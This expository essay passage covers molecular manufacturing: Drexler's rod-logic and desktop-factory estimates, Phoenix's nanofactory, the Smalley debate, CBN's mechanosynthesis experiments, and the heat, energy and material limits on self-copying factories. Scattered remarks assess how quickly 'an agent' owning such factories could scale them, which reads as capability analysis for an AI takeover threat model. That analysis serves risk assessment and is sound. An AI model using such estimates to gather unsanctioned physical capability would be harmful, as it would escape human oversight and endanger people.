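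A rough calculation shows how demanding this is. Coolant that is half ice absorbs about 150 joules per cubic centimetre, so removing 100,000 watts takes 0.65 litres per second. If the fluid enters through half of one face and leaves through the other half, it has to flow at 13 metres per second. Plain water that warms by 10 K would have to flow nearly four times as fast. The ice coolant makes the estimate plausible, and the estimate relies only on ordinary physics.

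Drexler's figure for one cubic centimetre does not carry over to a larger block, because the coolant has to enter through the surface. With coolant flowing at the same speed, an equally dense cube ten centimetres wide could run only a tenth of its processors at full speed. The figure is therefore a poor guide to a planet-sized computer, or even to a room packed with processors and no large gaps for plumbing.

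If a cubic centimetre of this hardware weighs one or two grams, a kilogram of it, divided into separately cooled cubes, would execute something like 10^24 instructions per second. A kilogram of present hardware performs about 10^16 FLOP per second on one kilowatt. Three of the eight orders of magnitude between them come from better efficiency, and the other five come from supplying the kilogram with about 100 million watts and removing the same amount of heat. An agent with a fixed supply of electricity would therefore gain a factor of about a thousand from rod logic.

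### From molecules to blocks

Drexler's factory starts with a solution of small organic molecules. Freitas and Merkle describe how it turns these molecules into a finished product, which might be 20 centimetres across.

Sorting comes first, because a single wrong molecule could jam the machinery or end up in the product. A wheel with pockets in its rim, shaped to fit one kind of molecule, turns in the wall between the solution and the factory's interior. The right molecules stick in the pockets on the outside, and a rod pushes them out on the inside. Some impurities still get through, so several wheels work in a row. If each wheel cuts the contamination a thousandfold, five wheels cut it by a factor of 10^15. The last wheels deliver the molecules in an orderly stream, all facing the same way.

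*Mechanosynthesis* is the use of mechanical positioning to guide a chemical reaction. In an ordinary flask, molecules collide at random and most collisions cause no reaction. A machine can press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot and hold it there. A force of one nanonewton acting over 0.1 nanometres supplies 10^-19 joules, or 24 kT. If all of that energy goes towards overcoming the reaction's energy barrier, the reaction runs e^24 times faster, or tens of billions of times. The reaction takes place in a vacuum so that a highly reactive molecule has nothing else to react with.

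Most of these reactions take place in *molecular mills*. One belt carries reactive molecules and another carries half-finished parts. Rollers press the two together at stations, and each station performs the same reaction on every part that passes, as on an assembly line. The motion of the belts drives each reaction, so a mill needs no instructions for each atom.

Drexler designed a programmable arm for making unusual parts. It is 100 nanometres long and 30 nanometres wide. Freitas and Merkle count about four million atoms and 49 parts in the arm, excluding its base and controls. It is slower and less efficient than a mill but can build many different things. Freitas estimates that an assembler with two arms and its own simple computer would fit into a cube about 88 nanometres wide.

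The mills in Drexler's example make blocks one micrometre wide. Larger arms join these into bigger blocks, and still larger arms join those, a process Drexler calls *convergent assembly*. The factory has ten stages, each with bigger machines that work less often. To show why so few stages are enough, he describes robots assembling a car from a thousand pieces, each of which smaller robots have assembled from a thousand smaller pieces. A thousand pieces form a block ten times as wide as one piece, so ten levels increase the width by a factor of 10^10, roughly the ratio of a car's width to an atom's. Freitas and Merkle calculate that a system that only doubles the width at each stage needs about 30 stages to get from one nanometre to one metre.

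The large stages do not slow the factory down much. At constant speed, joining pieces twice as large takes twice as long, so each stage takes half as long as the next. If the final join takes 100 seconds, all the earlier stages together take less than 100 seconds. The small stages also need little room. Halving the block size means joining eight times as many blocks per second, but each takes half as long, so the stage needs four times as many machines. Each machine has an eighth of the volume, so the stage takes up half the space.

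### One kilogram an hour

Drexler's main result was that a desktop factory weighing about a kilogram could make about a kilogram of product per hour. If it could make all of its own parts, it could copy itself in about an hour.

A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10^25 atoms, so the factory has to place 1.4 × 10^22 atoms per second. If each arm places a million atoms per second, the factory needs 1.4 × 10^16 arms. If each arm and its supports contain ten million atoms, together they would weigh less than three grams and fill about two cubic centimetres. The factory could therefore reach this output without improbably fast devices, and nearly the whole kilogram would be left for sorting, transport, structure and control. A kilogram of diamond fills less than a third of a litre, so a product that occupied a cube 20 centimetres wide would be mostly hollow.

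The factory would not need a power supply. Suppose its feedstock is acetone, the solvent in nail polish remover, which contains carbon, hydrogen and oxygen. The factory keeps the carbon and combines the hydrogen with oxygen, some of it from the air, to make water. Each kilogram of carbon yields 1.5 kilograms of water and releases about 17 megajoules, or 4.7 kilowatts if the factory processes a kilogram of carbon per hour. Drexler puts the waste heat at 1.1 kilowatts and the surplus power at 3.6 kilowatts. The chemical calculation confirms the sum of these two figures, but not how much of the energy becomes waste heat.

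The waste heat of 1.1 kilowatts comes to 4 megajoules per kilogram, or about 8 × 10^-20 joules per atom. Freitas and Merkle use a much higher figure for their own assembler because they assume it loses a full bond's energy as heat for every bond it forms. A carbon atom in diamond shares each of its four bonds with a neighbour, which makes two bonds per atom, or 1.1 × 10^-18 joules. They call this a theoretical minimum, but Drexler's figure is 14 times lower. No law of nature requires the loss of a full bond's energy. A machine that guides a reaction gently could recover part of it, as a reversible computer recovers its signal energy, but nobody knows how much could be recovered in real reactions.

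Their assembler would use far more energy than either figure. It floats in a liquid and gets its power from sound waves. It places roughly 200 atoms per second, so it needs about a million seconds to place as many atoms as it contains, and it draws power the whole time. Only about 0.001 percent of that energy goes into bonds.

| Estimate | Energy per kilogram of product | Power at one kilogram per hour |
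|---|---|---|
| Waste heat of Drexler's factory | 4 megajoules | 1.1 kilowatts |
| One full bond energy lost per bond | 56 megajoules | 16 kilowatts |
| Freitas and Merkle's assembler | 3.8 million megajoules | 1 gigawatt |

To make a kilogram per hour, an operator would need nearly 280 kilograms of these assemblers and the output of a large power station. Freitas and Merkle estimate that the electricity would cost about $100,000 per kilogram, and they expect later designs to do much better. The mature machine in the table's first row and the first machine in its last row differ by a factor of almost a million. An agent that acquired molecular manufacturing would presumably start near the bottom of the table.

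### Phoenix's nanofactory

Drexler gave his factory's mass, volume and output but left much of the machinery undesigned. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, notes that Drexler's account describes the layout only in general terms and omits the robots that join the blocks, the steps they perform and how they would receive instructions. His sharpest criticism is that each station in the mills performs only one reaction, so a factory that makes a wide range of parts needs a great many different stations, and nobody has worked out how many. Changing a single part could require a new set of stations.

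Phoenix therefore dropped the mills. His factory uses a very large number of identical programmable *fabricators*, each about 200 nanometres wide, which each make one block of about their own size. A solid diamond block 200 nanometres wide has 1.4 billion atoms, so a fabricator placing a million atoms per second would finish it in 23 minutes. Machines then join the blocks eight at a time, and every join doubles the width. After 19 doublings, the product is 10.5 centimetres wide and contains 1.4 × 10^17 original blocks. Phoenix expects a full cycle to take hours, depending on the fabricator.

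He chose 200 nanometres because a block of that size can hold a simple computer or a set of motors, yet is small enough to survive background radiation for a useful time. A few thousand fabricators share one computer, and the factory works around those that fail. The machines mostly follow fixed sequences of movements without sensors. The products can unfold after they leave the factory, so they can be larger than the factory itself.

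This simple design makes the factory bulky. It is about a metre wide, roughly ten times as wide as its product, and Phoenix warns that a primitive version may use a lot of power. He also used typical values where Drexler used pessimistic ones, because he wanted a preliminary engineering plan and not a proof of feasibility, so his numbers are weaker as lower bounds. He did show that convergent assembly itself needs no exotic machinery, but he assumed a working fabricator and all the chemistry it requires.

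### Where mechanics ends and chemistry begins

Some of Drexler's estimates apply standard engineering mechanics to very small objects. These deserve more confidence than the ones that assume reactions nobody had tested in 1992 would work as planned.

| Estimate | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Output per kilogram rises as machines shrink | Ordinary mechanics |
| Cooling of 100,000 watts per cubic centimetre | Fluid flow and the melting of ice |
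| Positioning to within 0.1 nanometres | Stiffness and thermal vibration |
| Gate volume and clock rate | Mechanics, if the molecular parts are stable |
| 10^16 instructions per second per watt | Theory of friction between molecular surfaces |
| One error in 10^15 operations | Thermal vibration, and reactions that do not go astray |
| One kilogram an hour, 1.1 kilowatts of heat | A complete set of reactions that waste little energy |

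The error rate depends on both. Drexler calculated that his arm could apply a molecule to the chosen end of a carbon-carbon double bond and hit the wrong place only once in 10^15 attempts. A simplified version of the calculation treats the arm as a spring. Suppose its tip has a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre. Pushing it aside by 0.12 nanometres, almost the distance between the two carbon atoms, takes

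½ × 20 × (1.2 × 10^-10)² ≈ 1.4 × 10^-19 joules

This energy is 35 kT, and the chance that thermal vibration supplies that much at a given moment is about e^-35, or somewhat less than one in 10^15. The mechanical part of the claim is sound if the arm is that stiff.

A perfectly placed tool can still fail. The molecule might stay on the tool, take a hydrogen atom from a neighbour, or make the surface rearrange. The spring calculation does not include the probabilities of these failures. They depend on the reaction, so each tool and each site on the workpiece needs its own analysis.

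How much the error rate matters depends on the size of the product. A solid diamond block one micrometre wide has 1.8 × 10^11 atoms. If placing each atom takes one operation and one operation in 10^15 fails, about one block in 5,700 contains a mistake. In a popular 1991 book quoted by Freitas and Merkle, Drexler gave a rate of one error in 10^12, which would make about one block in six faulty. A factory could work at either rate if it rejected faulty blocks or used designs that tolerate a wrong atom. At one error in 10^8, each block would contain an average of nearly 1,800 mistakes.

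Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler's minimal assembler has about 20 million atoms and tolerates one error in 10^8 operations. At that rate, a device of that size would contain 0.2 errors on average, so about four in five would have none. The chemistry of a first assembler could therefore be ten million times less reliable than that of the mature factory.

Phoenix argues that a few reliable reactions would be enough to build solid diamond, and that a designer could make most mechanical parts from it by specifying only their shape, as long as no feature is smaller than about a nanometre. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that his proposal does not include a "universal assembler" that could make any possible object. It does require at least one set of reactions that a machine can repeat billions of times, and ordinary mechanics cannot establish whether such a set exists.

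## Can Drexler's machines be built?

Drexler's factory would violate no known law of nature, but nobody has built any of its molecular machinery. Scientists have argued since 2001 about whether a machine can do chemistry by pressing molecules together at chosen points, for most of that time with few experiments to draw on. In December 2025 a Canadian company reported that it could reliably remove single hydrogen atoms this way. By mid-2026 it had also added carbon atoms, in patterns of up to 18. A factory that makes a kilogram per hour would have to place about 10^22 atoms per second.

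### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, attacked Drexler's idea in Scientific American in September 2001. He pointed out that when two atoms bond, perhaps a dozen atoms around them shift at the same time. He assumed that an assembler would need a finger to control each of these atoms. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit around the reaction. They would also be too sticky, because a finger that holds an atom firmly enough to carry it may be unable to let go.

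Drexler replied in an open letter on the website of the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded. He said he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, and the surrounding atoms would rearrange as they do in any reaction. He noted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers.

Drexler and Smalley continued the argument in December 2003 in C&EN, a magazine for chemists. The magazine's *Drexler Smalley Debate* notes in its introduction that Smalley had scientific objections but also believed that talk of nanotechnology's dangers threatened public support for the field. In his reply, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, a concession that the Foresight Institute has publicised. But he argued that enzymes work in water, so a machine that depended on them could never make steel or a silicon crystal.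 Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes, only conveyors and positioning devices. Smalley then argued that simple mechanical motion in a few directions cannot steer a reaction, because so many atoms have to move in the right way at once.

This last argument is Smalley's best, because an experiment can test it. The recent Canadian experiments gave evidence against it. Their machine made its final approach in a straight line towards the target, and the intended product formed more than nine times out of ten. But Smalley was right that the surrounding atoms matter, since the same motion against a differently prepared surface gave a mixture of products.

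The New Atlantis (2004) commented soon after the exchange that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler. That was fair regarding the objection about fingers, but the failure of that objection doesn't show that his design would work.

### Water, heat and stiffness

The physicist Richard Jones made a more careful case in his book *Soft Machines* (2004). At the scale of a protein, water behaves like thick syrup, molecules constantly jostle everything, and surfaces tend to stick together. Living cells make use of these conditions. A protein folds because jostling moves it through many shapes and stickiness holds it in the right one. Drexler's designs use stiff parts to resist the jostling and a vacuum to keep water out. Jones expected designs like those of biology to be much easier to make, though he did not claim that Drexler's designs break a law of physics.

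Drexler's supporters answer that evolution never had the chance to produce diamond machinery, because it started in water and proceeded by small changes, each of which had to leave a working organism. The lack of diamond gears in nature is therefore weak evidence that such machinery can't be built, much like the lack of jet engines in birds.

Jones's specific worries are harder to dismiss, and only experiments on real parts can settle them. In a cube of diamond 2.5 nanometres wide, the size of one of Drexler's logic gates, about a fifth of the atoms are on the surface. Surface atoms have fewer neighbours and may rearrange into a shape the designer did not intend. Friction between such parts could also be higher than Drexler calculated. A factory would also have to admit its feedstock while keeping out every stray molecule of water or oxygen.

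Ribosomes show that molecular machines can have a high output per kilogram. A bacterial ribosome adds up to about 20 amino acids, or roughly 300 atoms, to a growing protein each second. It weighs as much as 23,000 amino acids, so it produces its own weight in about 20 minutes. Drexler's factory would need an hour, although this comparison leaves out the rest of the cell, which supplies the ribosome.

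Accuracy is also possible, but it takes extra work. According to MIT Technology Review, ribosomes make about one error in 10,000, and DNA copying, which cells check and correct, has an error rate of about one in a billion. By comparison, chemists consider an error rate of one in a hundred good for a reaction.

Freitas and Merkle quote a description of the assembler as a programmable catalyst, which would bring reactants together as an enzyme does but could change its tools and follow instructions. The analogy with biology supports the principle of positioning molecules, but it provides no evidence about the particular reactions that would build diamond by adding carbon to a stiff solid in a vacuum. A ribosome, by contrast, forms the same kind of bond every time, between parts from a set of about 20, and the finished chain then folds by itself.

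### Which reactions?

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham whose research involves moving atoms, pressed this point in a long exchange of letters with Chris Phoenix in 2004 and 2005. He objected that advocates kept describing factories without specifying the surface chemistry in enough detail for anyone to test it. Phoenix maintained that a few reliable reactions would be enough, and Moriarty asked him to show those reactions.

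The US National Research Council reached a similar judgement in *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review Congress had requested. Its committee accepted that theorists could calculate the speed, error rate and efficiency of such factories, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict what values engineers would eventually achieve or which research path would be best. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments connected to the theoretical models.

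The theorists did become more specific. In 1997 MIT Technology Review described four tools for building diamond, whose surface normally has a coat of hydrogen that keeps it from reacting:

- A hydrogen abstraction tool pulls a hydrogen atom off the surface and leaves a free bond.
- A dimer deposition tool places a pair of carbon atoms on two free bonds.
- A carbene insertion tool adds a single, highly reactive carbon atom.
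- A hydrogen deposition tool caps free bonds that are no longer needed.

In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published designs for a more complete set of nine tools made of carbon, hydrogen and germanium. They used quantum chemistry to calculate the energies of 65 reaction sequences, with 328 steps in total, and of hundreds of possible side reactions. In these calculations, the tools can build diamond, reload themselves and make more tools. This answered much of Moriarty's complaint about missing detail. But Freitas and Merkle expected high reliability only at 80 K and moderate reliability at room temperature.

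### Moving atoms with a needle

The scanning tunnelling microscope brings a sharp metal tip to within about a nanometre of a surface and measures the current that flows between them. It can also move atoms. IBM scientists used one to spell "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface cooled to 4 K. The xenon atoms were only weakly bound to the nickel, whereas the atoms in a diamond machine must be joined by strong covalent bonds.

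Most of this work pushes or pulls atoms sideways across a surface. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) reviews two decades of experiments by Moriarty's group and explains why placing an atom from above is harder. Microscopists routinely reshape a tip by pressing it into a surface, so the contact that delivers an atom can also change the tip.

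In their own experiments, they loaded a tip by pushing it five nanometres into copper, then pressed it down again to release the copper atoms one by one. They managed five single atoms in a row but call such a run "the exception rather than the norm". Usually a clump of two or more atoms soon comes off instead. Other groups have released single atoms consistently over hundreds of attempts. Working from above also let Moriarty's group arrange three copper atoms in a compact triangle. When they pushed the third atom sideways against a pair, the three always formed a line.

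Neighbouring atoms are another difficulty. The group used the force of a tip to flip pairs of silicon atoms between two tilted positions. In hundreds of trials on the natural surface, they never flipped one pair without disturbing a neighbour. They also tried and failed to transfer a hydrogen atom from a tip to a free silicon bond. Two other groups succeeded in 2017, which gave experimenters a way to repair mistakes in a hydrogen coat.

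The most useful method of atomic construction so far combines a microscope with ordinary chemistry. An operator uses a current from the microscope to remove selected hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, then lets in a gas that reacts only at the bare spots. Researchers have made transistors with a single phosphorus atom this way, and the Texas company Zyvex Labs sells equipment for the patterning step. However, the gas molecules land in random orientations. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method has achieved atomic precision for only a few elements and source molecules.

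### CBN's upside-down microscope

Barrera and colleagues work at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, which receives research funding from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company. Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors. Their method deals with the old problem that nobody knows how the atoms at the end of a metal tip are arranged.

They reversed the usual roles of probe and surface. The workpiece is a clean, flat patch of silicon, tens of nanometres wide, at the end of the probe. Tall molecules of known structure are scattered over the surface below, and each serves as a sharp tip. Passing the probe over a molecule produces an image of the workpiece. The molecule can then react with the workpiece, after which the operator moves to a fresh molecule to inspect the result and take the next step.

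Each molecule is a small cage on three legs. A germanium atom at the top of the cage holds two carbon atoms in a row, capped by an iodine atom. Applying about four volts removes the iodine and leaves the outer carbon atom with a free bond. This is essentially the hydrogen abstraction tool that MIT Technology Review described in 1997. The operator lines it up with a hydrogen atom on the workpiece, sets the voltage to zero and brings the two together, going 0.05 nanometres deeper on each attempt until something changes.

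Moving the hydrogen atom from silicon to carbon releases about 2 electronvolts, but a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts initially blocks the move. At 4.4 K that barrier is more than 3,000 kT, so heat would never carry the atom across. As the molecule comes closer, the calculated barrier shrinks to zero and the atom moves over. Barrera and colleagues removed the intended atom in 27 of 28 trials, using mechanical motion alone.

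In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule to add carbon. They first removed two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a groove in the silicon surface, then brought the molecule up between the two exposed sites. According to their calculations, the outer atom of the molecule's carbon pair bonds to one side, the pair's link to the germanium breaks as the probe retracts, and the loose end drops onto the other side. The procedure worked in 184 of 197 attempts. The largest pattern was an X of nine carbon pairs (18 atoms).

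They could also add a second pair to the first, making a chain of four carbon atoms with both ends attached to the silicon. Putting two such chains side by side took four steps, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent, so the chance that all four go right is about 70 percent. At the average success rate of 93 percent, a structure that needed 100 steps would come out perfect less than once in a thousand tries.

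The tool was much less selective on silicon without the hydrogen coat. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 trials and often tore out a silicon atom instead. At that success rate, the team could plan no more than about five steps in a row.

They traced the problem partly to the carbon pair's bonds to the germanium atom and to the workpiece, which take almost the same energy to break, 5.21 and 5.18 electronvolts. Replacing the germanium atom with carbon strengthened the tool's bond to the pair to 5.49 electronvolts. The new tool, which also had shorter legs, removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials, 63 of them at 4 K and 100 at 77 K. The team used it to cut an L-shaped pit by removing about ten atoms. Sometimes a contact knocked a second silicon atom loose, but they could pick that atom up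 in another step.

### How strong is this evidence?

These experiments show that a machine can make and break chosen covalent bonds by controlling position and force. Placing hydrogen, removing hydrogen and placing a carbon pair correspond to three of the four tools from 1997, although all the experiments used silicon instead of diamond. The improvement from 54 to 93 percent on a prepared surface and the redesigned tool for removing silicon suggest that chemists can fix unreliable steps once they understand them.

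The error rates remain far from what a factory needs. Even 163 successes without a failure show only that the tool fails less than about 2 percent of the time, with 95 percent confidence. Drexler's minimal assembler would tolerate one error in 10^8 operations. The team would need about 300 million successes in a row to demonstrate that rate directly.

There is also some doubt about what the images show. Alonso Perez and colleagues recall that microscopists, including themselves, once saw bright lines between molecules where they expected hydrogen bonds. Similar lines later appeared between atoms that had no bond, because the molecule on the microscope's tip was bending. They warn that "the most misleading images are often those that directly confirm our expectations". CBN identifies its structures mainly by comparing images with simulations. Cowie and colleagues also support their identification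 of the carbon pairs in other ways, such as ruling out known surface defects, and it is probably right. The final shape of the L-shaped pit is less certain, and Blue and colleagues call their model of it only plausible.

All three CBN papers come from a company that wants to sell this technology and has filed patents on it. Blue and colleagues keep their underlying data private as intellectual property, though academics can request some of it. Confidence would increase more if an outside laboratory repeated the work than if CBN made another pattern.

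A factory would also have to work very differently from the microscope. Each of CBN's tools can be used for only one reaction, while a factory's tools would have to reload millions of times. The experiments run at 77 K or below, but Drexler's arm would work at room temperature. The carbon structures are still only a few atoms high, so nobody has tested whether the method can build a solid block with moving parts.

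### Can AI speed up the work?

*Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) calls fabrication time and the need for expert operators a fundamental problem. Machine learning already helps recognise features in microscope images and recondition worn tips, and the roadmap recommends extending it to every fabrication step.

*Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes a system that goes further. Image-recognition software finds each molecule on a surface, another program plans the route, and a third, trained by reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error), chooses the settings for moving the molecule. The system built an artificial version of graphene's honeycomb lattice, but it did so by moving whole molecules into place, which is easier than forming a planned covalent bond.

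These results concern the operation of microscopes. There is less evidence that AI speeds up the design of molecular tools. CBN modelled its reactions with conventional quantum chemistry. The only use of AI that Blue and colleagues declare for their manuscript is asking Microsoft Copilot to anticipate reviewers' objections. An AI system could probably screen many more candidate tools than a human team, but somebody would still have to synthesise the promising ones and test them on a surface, where unexpected side reactions show up.

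### From 18 atoms to a kilogram an hour

The table compares present experiments with a ribosome and with Drexler's requirements. The carbon placement speed of one pair per hour is a guess, since Cowie and colleagues give no time per step. Each placement involves several slow scans of the surface.

| System | Size of product | Atoms per second, per device | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosome | Thousands of atoms | 300 | 1 in 10,000 |
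| CBN, removing hydrogen | Single atoms | – | 1 in 28 |
| CBN, placing carbon pairs | 18 carbon atoms | 0.0006 (guess) | 1 in 15 |
| CBN, removing silicon | About 10 atoms removed | – | 0 in 163 |
| Drexler's minimal assembler | 20 million atoms | – | 1 in 10^8 tolerated |
| Drexler's factory | 1 kilogram per hour | 1 million | 1 in 10^15 calculated |

At one pair per hour, a single microscope would need 200 billion times the age of the universe to place the atoms in a kilogram of carbon. The factory has to place 1.4 × 10^22 atoms per second, which is about 25 orders of magnitude faster. The guess of an hour per pair hardly affects this conclusion, because the gap would still be almost 22 orders of magnitude if automation cut that time to a second.

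About nine of the 25 orders of magnitude come from the speed of each device, and shrinking the devices could provide much of that, since a short arm completes its strokes faster. The other 16 come from the number of devices. Nobody could manufacture 10^16 microscopes, so molecular arms would have to build most of the other arms. One of Drexler's arms contains about four million atoms, over 200,000 times as many as CBN's largest carbon pattern.

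## How fast could factories copy themselves, and what would stop them?

If molecular arms have to build most of the other arms, the time they need depends on how quickly such machinery can copy itself. The machinery's doubling time in hours is its mass divided by the mass of copies it makes per hour. Other products don't count, so a bakery may bake its own weight in bread within weeks without adding any baking capacity.

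This assumes that a copy starts work only once it is complete. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, notes that the system takes 69 percent as long to double if every new part goes to work immediately. But he expects most designs to wait for complete copies because that is simpler.

The fastest bacteria double in 15 to 20 minutes, while Drexler's desktop factory would take about an hour. *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory* (Freitas, 2006) assumes a heavier household machine that weighs 10 kilograms and makes one kilogram per hour, so it would need ten hours to copy itself. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall considered a slow assembler that performs 100 reactions per second and doubles in about 28 hours. He calculated that after 60 doublings, or 69 days, one assembler would have multiplied into enough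 assemblers to perform 10^20 reactions per second. If each reaction places one carbon atom, together they would place about 7 grams of carbon per hour.

Economies grow far more slowly, partly because people consume most of what they produce. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay on the history of economic output, estimates that the world economy took 1,000 years to double for the first time after year 0. The doubling that ended in 1975 took 15 years, and later ones have taken 20 years or more. The solar industry has doubled its total capacity about every three years, even though it sells its panels instead of using them all to power new panel factories.

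| System | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Fastest bacteria | 15 to 20 minutes |
| Drexler's desktop factory | 1 hour |
| Freitas's household factory | 10 hours |
| Hall's slow assembler | 28 hours |
| Freitas and Merkle's floating assembler | 12 days |
| Solar capacity, recent trend | 3 years |
| World economy, recent trend | 20 years or more |

### Where hourly doubling ends

One kilogram that doubles every hour becomes 2^24 kilograms, or about 17 million, after a day. Drexler's factory gives off 1.1 kilowatts of waste heat per kilogram of its own mass, and the Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. The two are equal when the factories weigh

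1.2 × 10^17 / 1,100 ≈ 1.1 × 10^14 kilograms

Factories that doubled their mass about every hour would grow from one kilogram to about 10^14 kilograms in 46.6 doublings, or just under 47 hours. With their heat added, the Earth would have to radiate twice as much heat as it does now. This would make its surface about 50 °C hotter, even before extra water vapour in the air trapped more heat.

At that point there would be one factory for every five square metres of the Earth's surface, including the oceans. Together they would contain about a tenth as much carbon as all living things, going by Freitas's inventory, so the planet would overheat well before it ran out of carbon.

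Efficiency hardly changes the timing. Freitas cites Drexler's figures of about 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram of product if the designers do not try to save energy, and 0.1 megajoules if nearly every step is reversible.

| Heat per kilogram of product | Heat per kilogram of factory | Time until heat equals absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | 28 kilowatts | 42 hours |
| 4 megajoules (Drexler's factory) | 1.1 kilowatts | 47 hours |
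| 0.1 megajoules | 28 watts | 52 hours |

A thousandfold improvement in efficiency delays the limit by only ten hours. Faster machinery does not help either. Hall estimates that a molecular mill of 10^10 atoms could make a billion 10,000-atom parts per second, processing its own weight in a millisecond. Even at 4 megajoules per kilogram of product, one kilogram of these mills would give off 4 billion watts, so they could run at full speed only in tiny amounts.

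### Growth that follows area

The factories also need energy. When the feedstock that powers them runs short, they have to make diamond from carbon dioxide, which takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram of diamond.

Sunlight is the most plentiful source of energy at the Earth's surface. A system that runs on it cannot double much faster than its *energy payback time*, the time its collectors need to gather the energy used to build them. A typical square metre of ground receives about 200 watts, averaged over day and night. A collector with 20 percent efficiency turns this into 40 watts, or 3.5 megajoules per day. Present solar panels weigh more than 10 kilograms per square metre, mostly glass and metal, and take about a year to gather the energy used to make them. A film that weighed 100 grams per square metre and took 100 megajoules per kilogram to make would do so in three days.

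To double every hour with that energy requirement, the collectors and the factory together could weigh at most 1.4 grams per square metre of collector. Kitchen foil weighs about 30 times as much. Hourly doubling therefore needs a store of fuel, and growth slows when the fuel runs out.

Solar-powered machinery can grow exponentially while it has empty land to spread into. But if it can expand only at its outer edge, and the edge moves at a steady speed, its area grows with the square of time, so in ten times as long it covers a hundred times the area. Once it has covered all the available land, its output stops growing.

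Freitas calculates how fast a swarm of solar-powered machines could copy itself if the machines floated in the air and built the copies from its carbon dioxide. Machines with a radius of one micrometre would double in roughly three hours until they weighed 1.4 × 10^12 kilograms in total. They would then block most of the sunlight from one another, and the swarm could make only about 140,000 tonnes of new machines per second, however large it grew. Each doubling after that point would take twice as long as the one before, so the ninth of these would take a month. Freitas calls this slowdown the "opacity brake effect".

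### Scarce elements, missing parts and transport

A factory can copy itself only as fast as it can gather the ingredient that is hardest to find. Published designs for molecular machines contain between 3.7 and 8 percent sulphur, while living things contain 0.2 percent and the Earth's crust even less. Freitas estimates that a machine gathering its sulphur from its surroundings could take up to 41 times as long to copy itself. He expects designers to avoid some shortages by choosing other elements, so this limit comes from present designs rather than physical law.

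Parts that a factory cannot make are harder to replace. If 1 percent of each desktop factory's mass were a component that had to come from ordinary industry, the factories would need 1.1 billion tonnes of it by hour 47, more than half the weight of steel the world produces in a year. Long before then, they could grow only as fast as the industry that supplied them.

Transport also could not keep up. The factories built in the last hour, half of the total, would weigh 5 × 10^13 kilograms, which is more than four years of the world's seaborne trade. Freitas calculates that machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point, but only six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced ones. Distance therefore does little to limit machines that somebody has already distributed, but it strongly limits factories that depend on shared mines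 and ports.

Freitas and Merkle point out that the usual growth formulas describe replicators that copy themselves forever, whereas a real one would eventually fail or switch to other work. Even if half of all new factories did not work, the working population would still grow by 50 percent per cycle instead of 100, and would double in 1.7 cycles instead of one. A flaw in the shared design would be much more serious, because every copy would have it.

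### How much waste heat can the Earth bear?

The climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in the 1960s that if energy use kept growing at its rate at the time, human waste heat would rival the energy from the Sun in less than 200 years. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) quotes this estimate and adds that waste heat still contributes negligibly to global warming compared with carbon emissions. People now use about 2 × 10^13 watts. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, it would take roughly 440 years to equal the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

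The climate would suffer much sooner than that. In *Nanomedicine*, Freitas reports speculation among climatologists that an extra 2 × 10^15 watts could melt the polar ice caps, and he takes 10^15 watts as a fairly liberal ceiling. Spread over the whole Earth, 10^15 watts is about 2 watts per square metre, roughly half the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The ceiling is a judgement about acceptable damage, so someone who cared less about the climate could exceed it. Factories that doubled every hour and gave off 1.1 kilowatts per kilogram would reach the ceiling in about 40 hours.

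Freitas assumes that working molecular machinery gives off 10 kilowatts per kilogram. The ceiling then allows 10^11 kilograms, or 10 kilograms for each of ten billion people. If the machinery gave off 1.1 kilowatts per kilogram, like Drexler's factory, each person's share would be about 90 kilograms. Idle machinery does not count toward the limit. In 2006 Freitas suggested that such an allowance might one day become international law. He also expected manufacturers to prevent household factories from copying themselves, because customers who could make their own would stop buying them. This commercial obstacle would not restrain an agent that owned its factories and had no customers.

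The ceiling applies to heat from sources that add to sunlight, such as fuel and nuclear reactors. Solar panels mostly use energy that would have warmed the ground anyway, but they add heat where they are darker than the ground. A bright desert reflects about 35 percent of sunlight and a panel about 10 percent. With 250 watts of sunlight per square metre, each square metre of panel makes the Earth absorb about 60 extra watts and delivers 50 watts of electricity. Over dark ocean, the extra heat is close to zero. An agent that wanted to avoid heating the Earth could therefore use much more than 10^15 watts by putting panels over dark surfaces, though they would shade whatever lived below.

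### Heat as a brake and as an alarm

Drexler warned in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* that tough artificial "bacteria" might reduce the living world to dust within days, an idea that became known as *grey goo*. These machines would have to digest living matter in the open, which a desktop factory that needs purified solvent could not do. Freitas set out to calculate how fast such machines could spread if someone built them.

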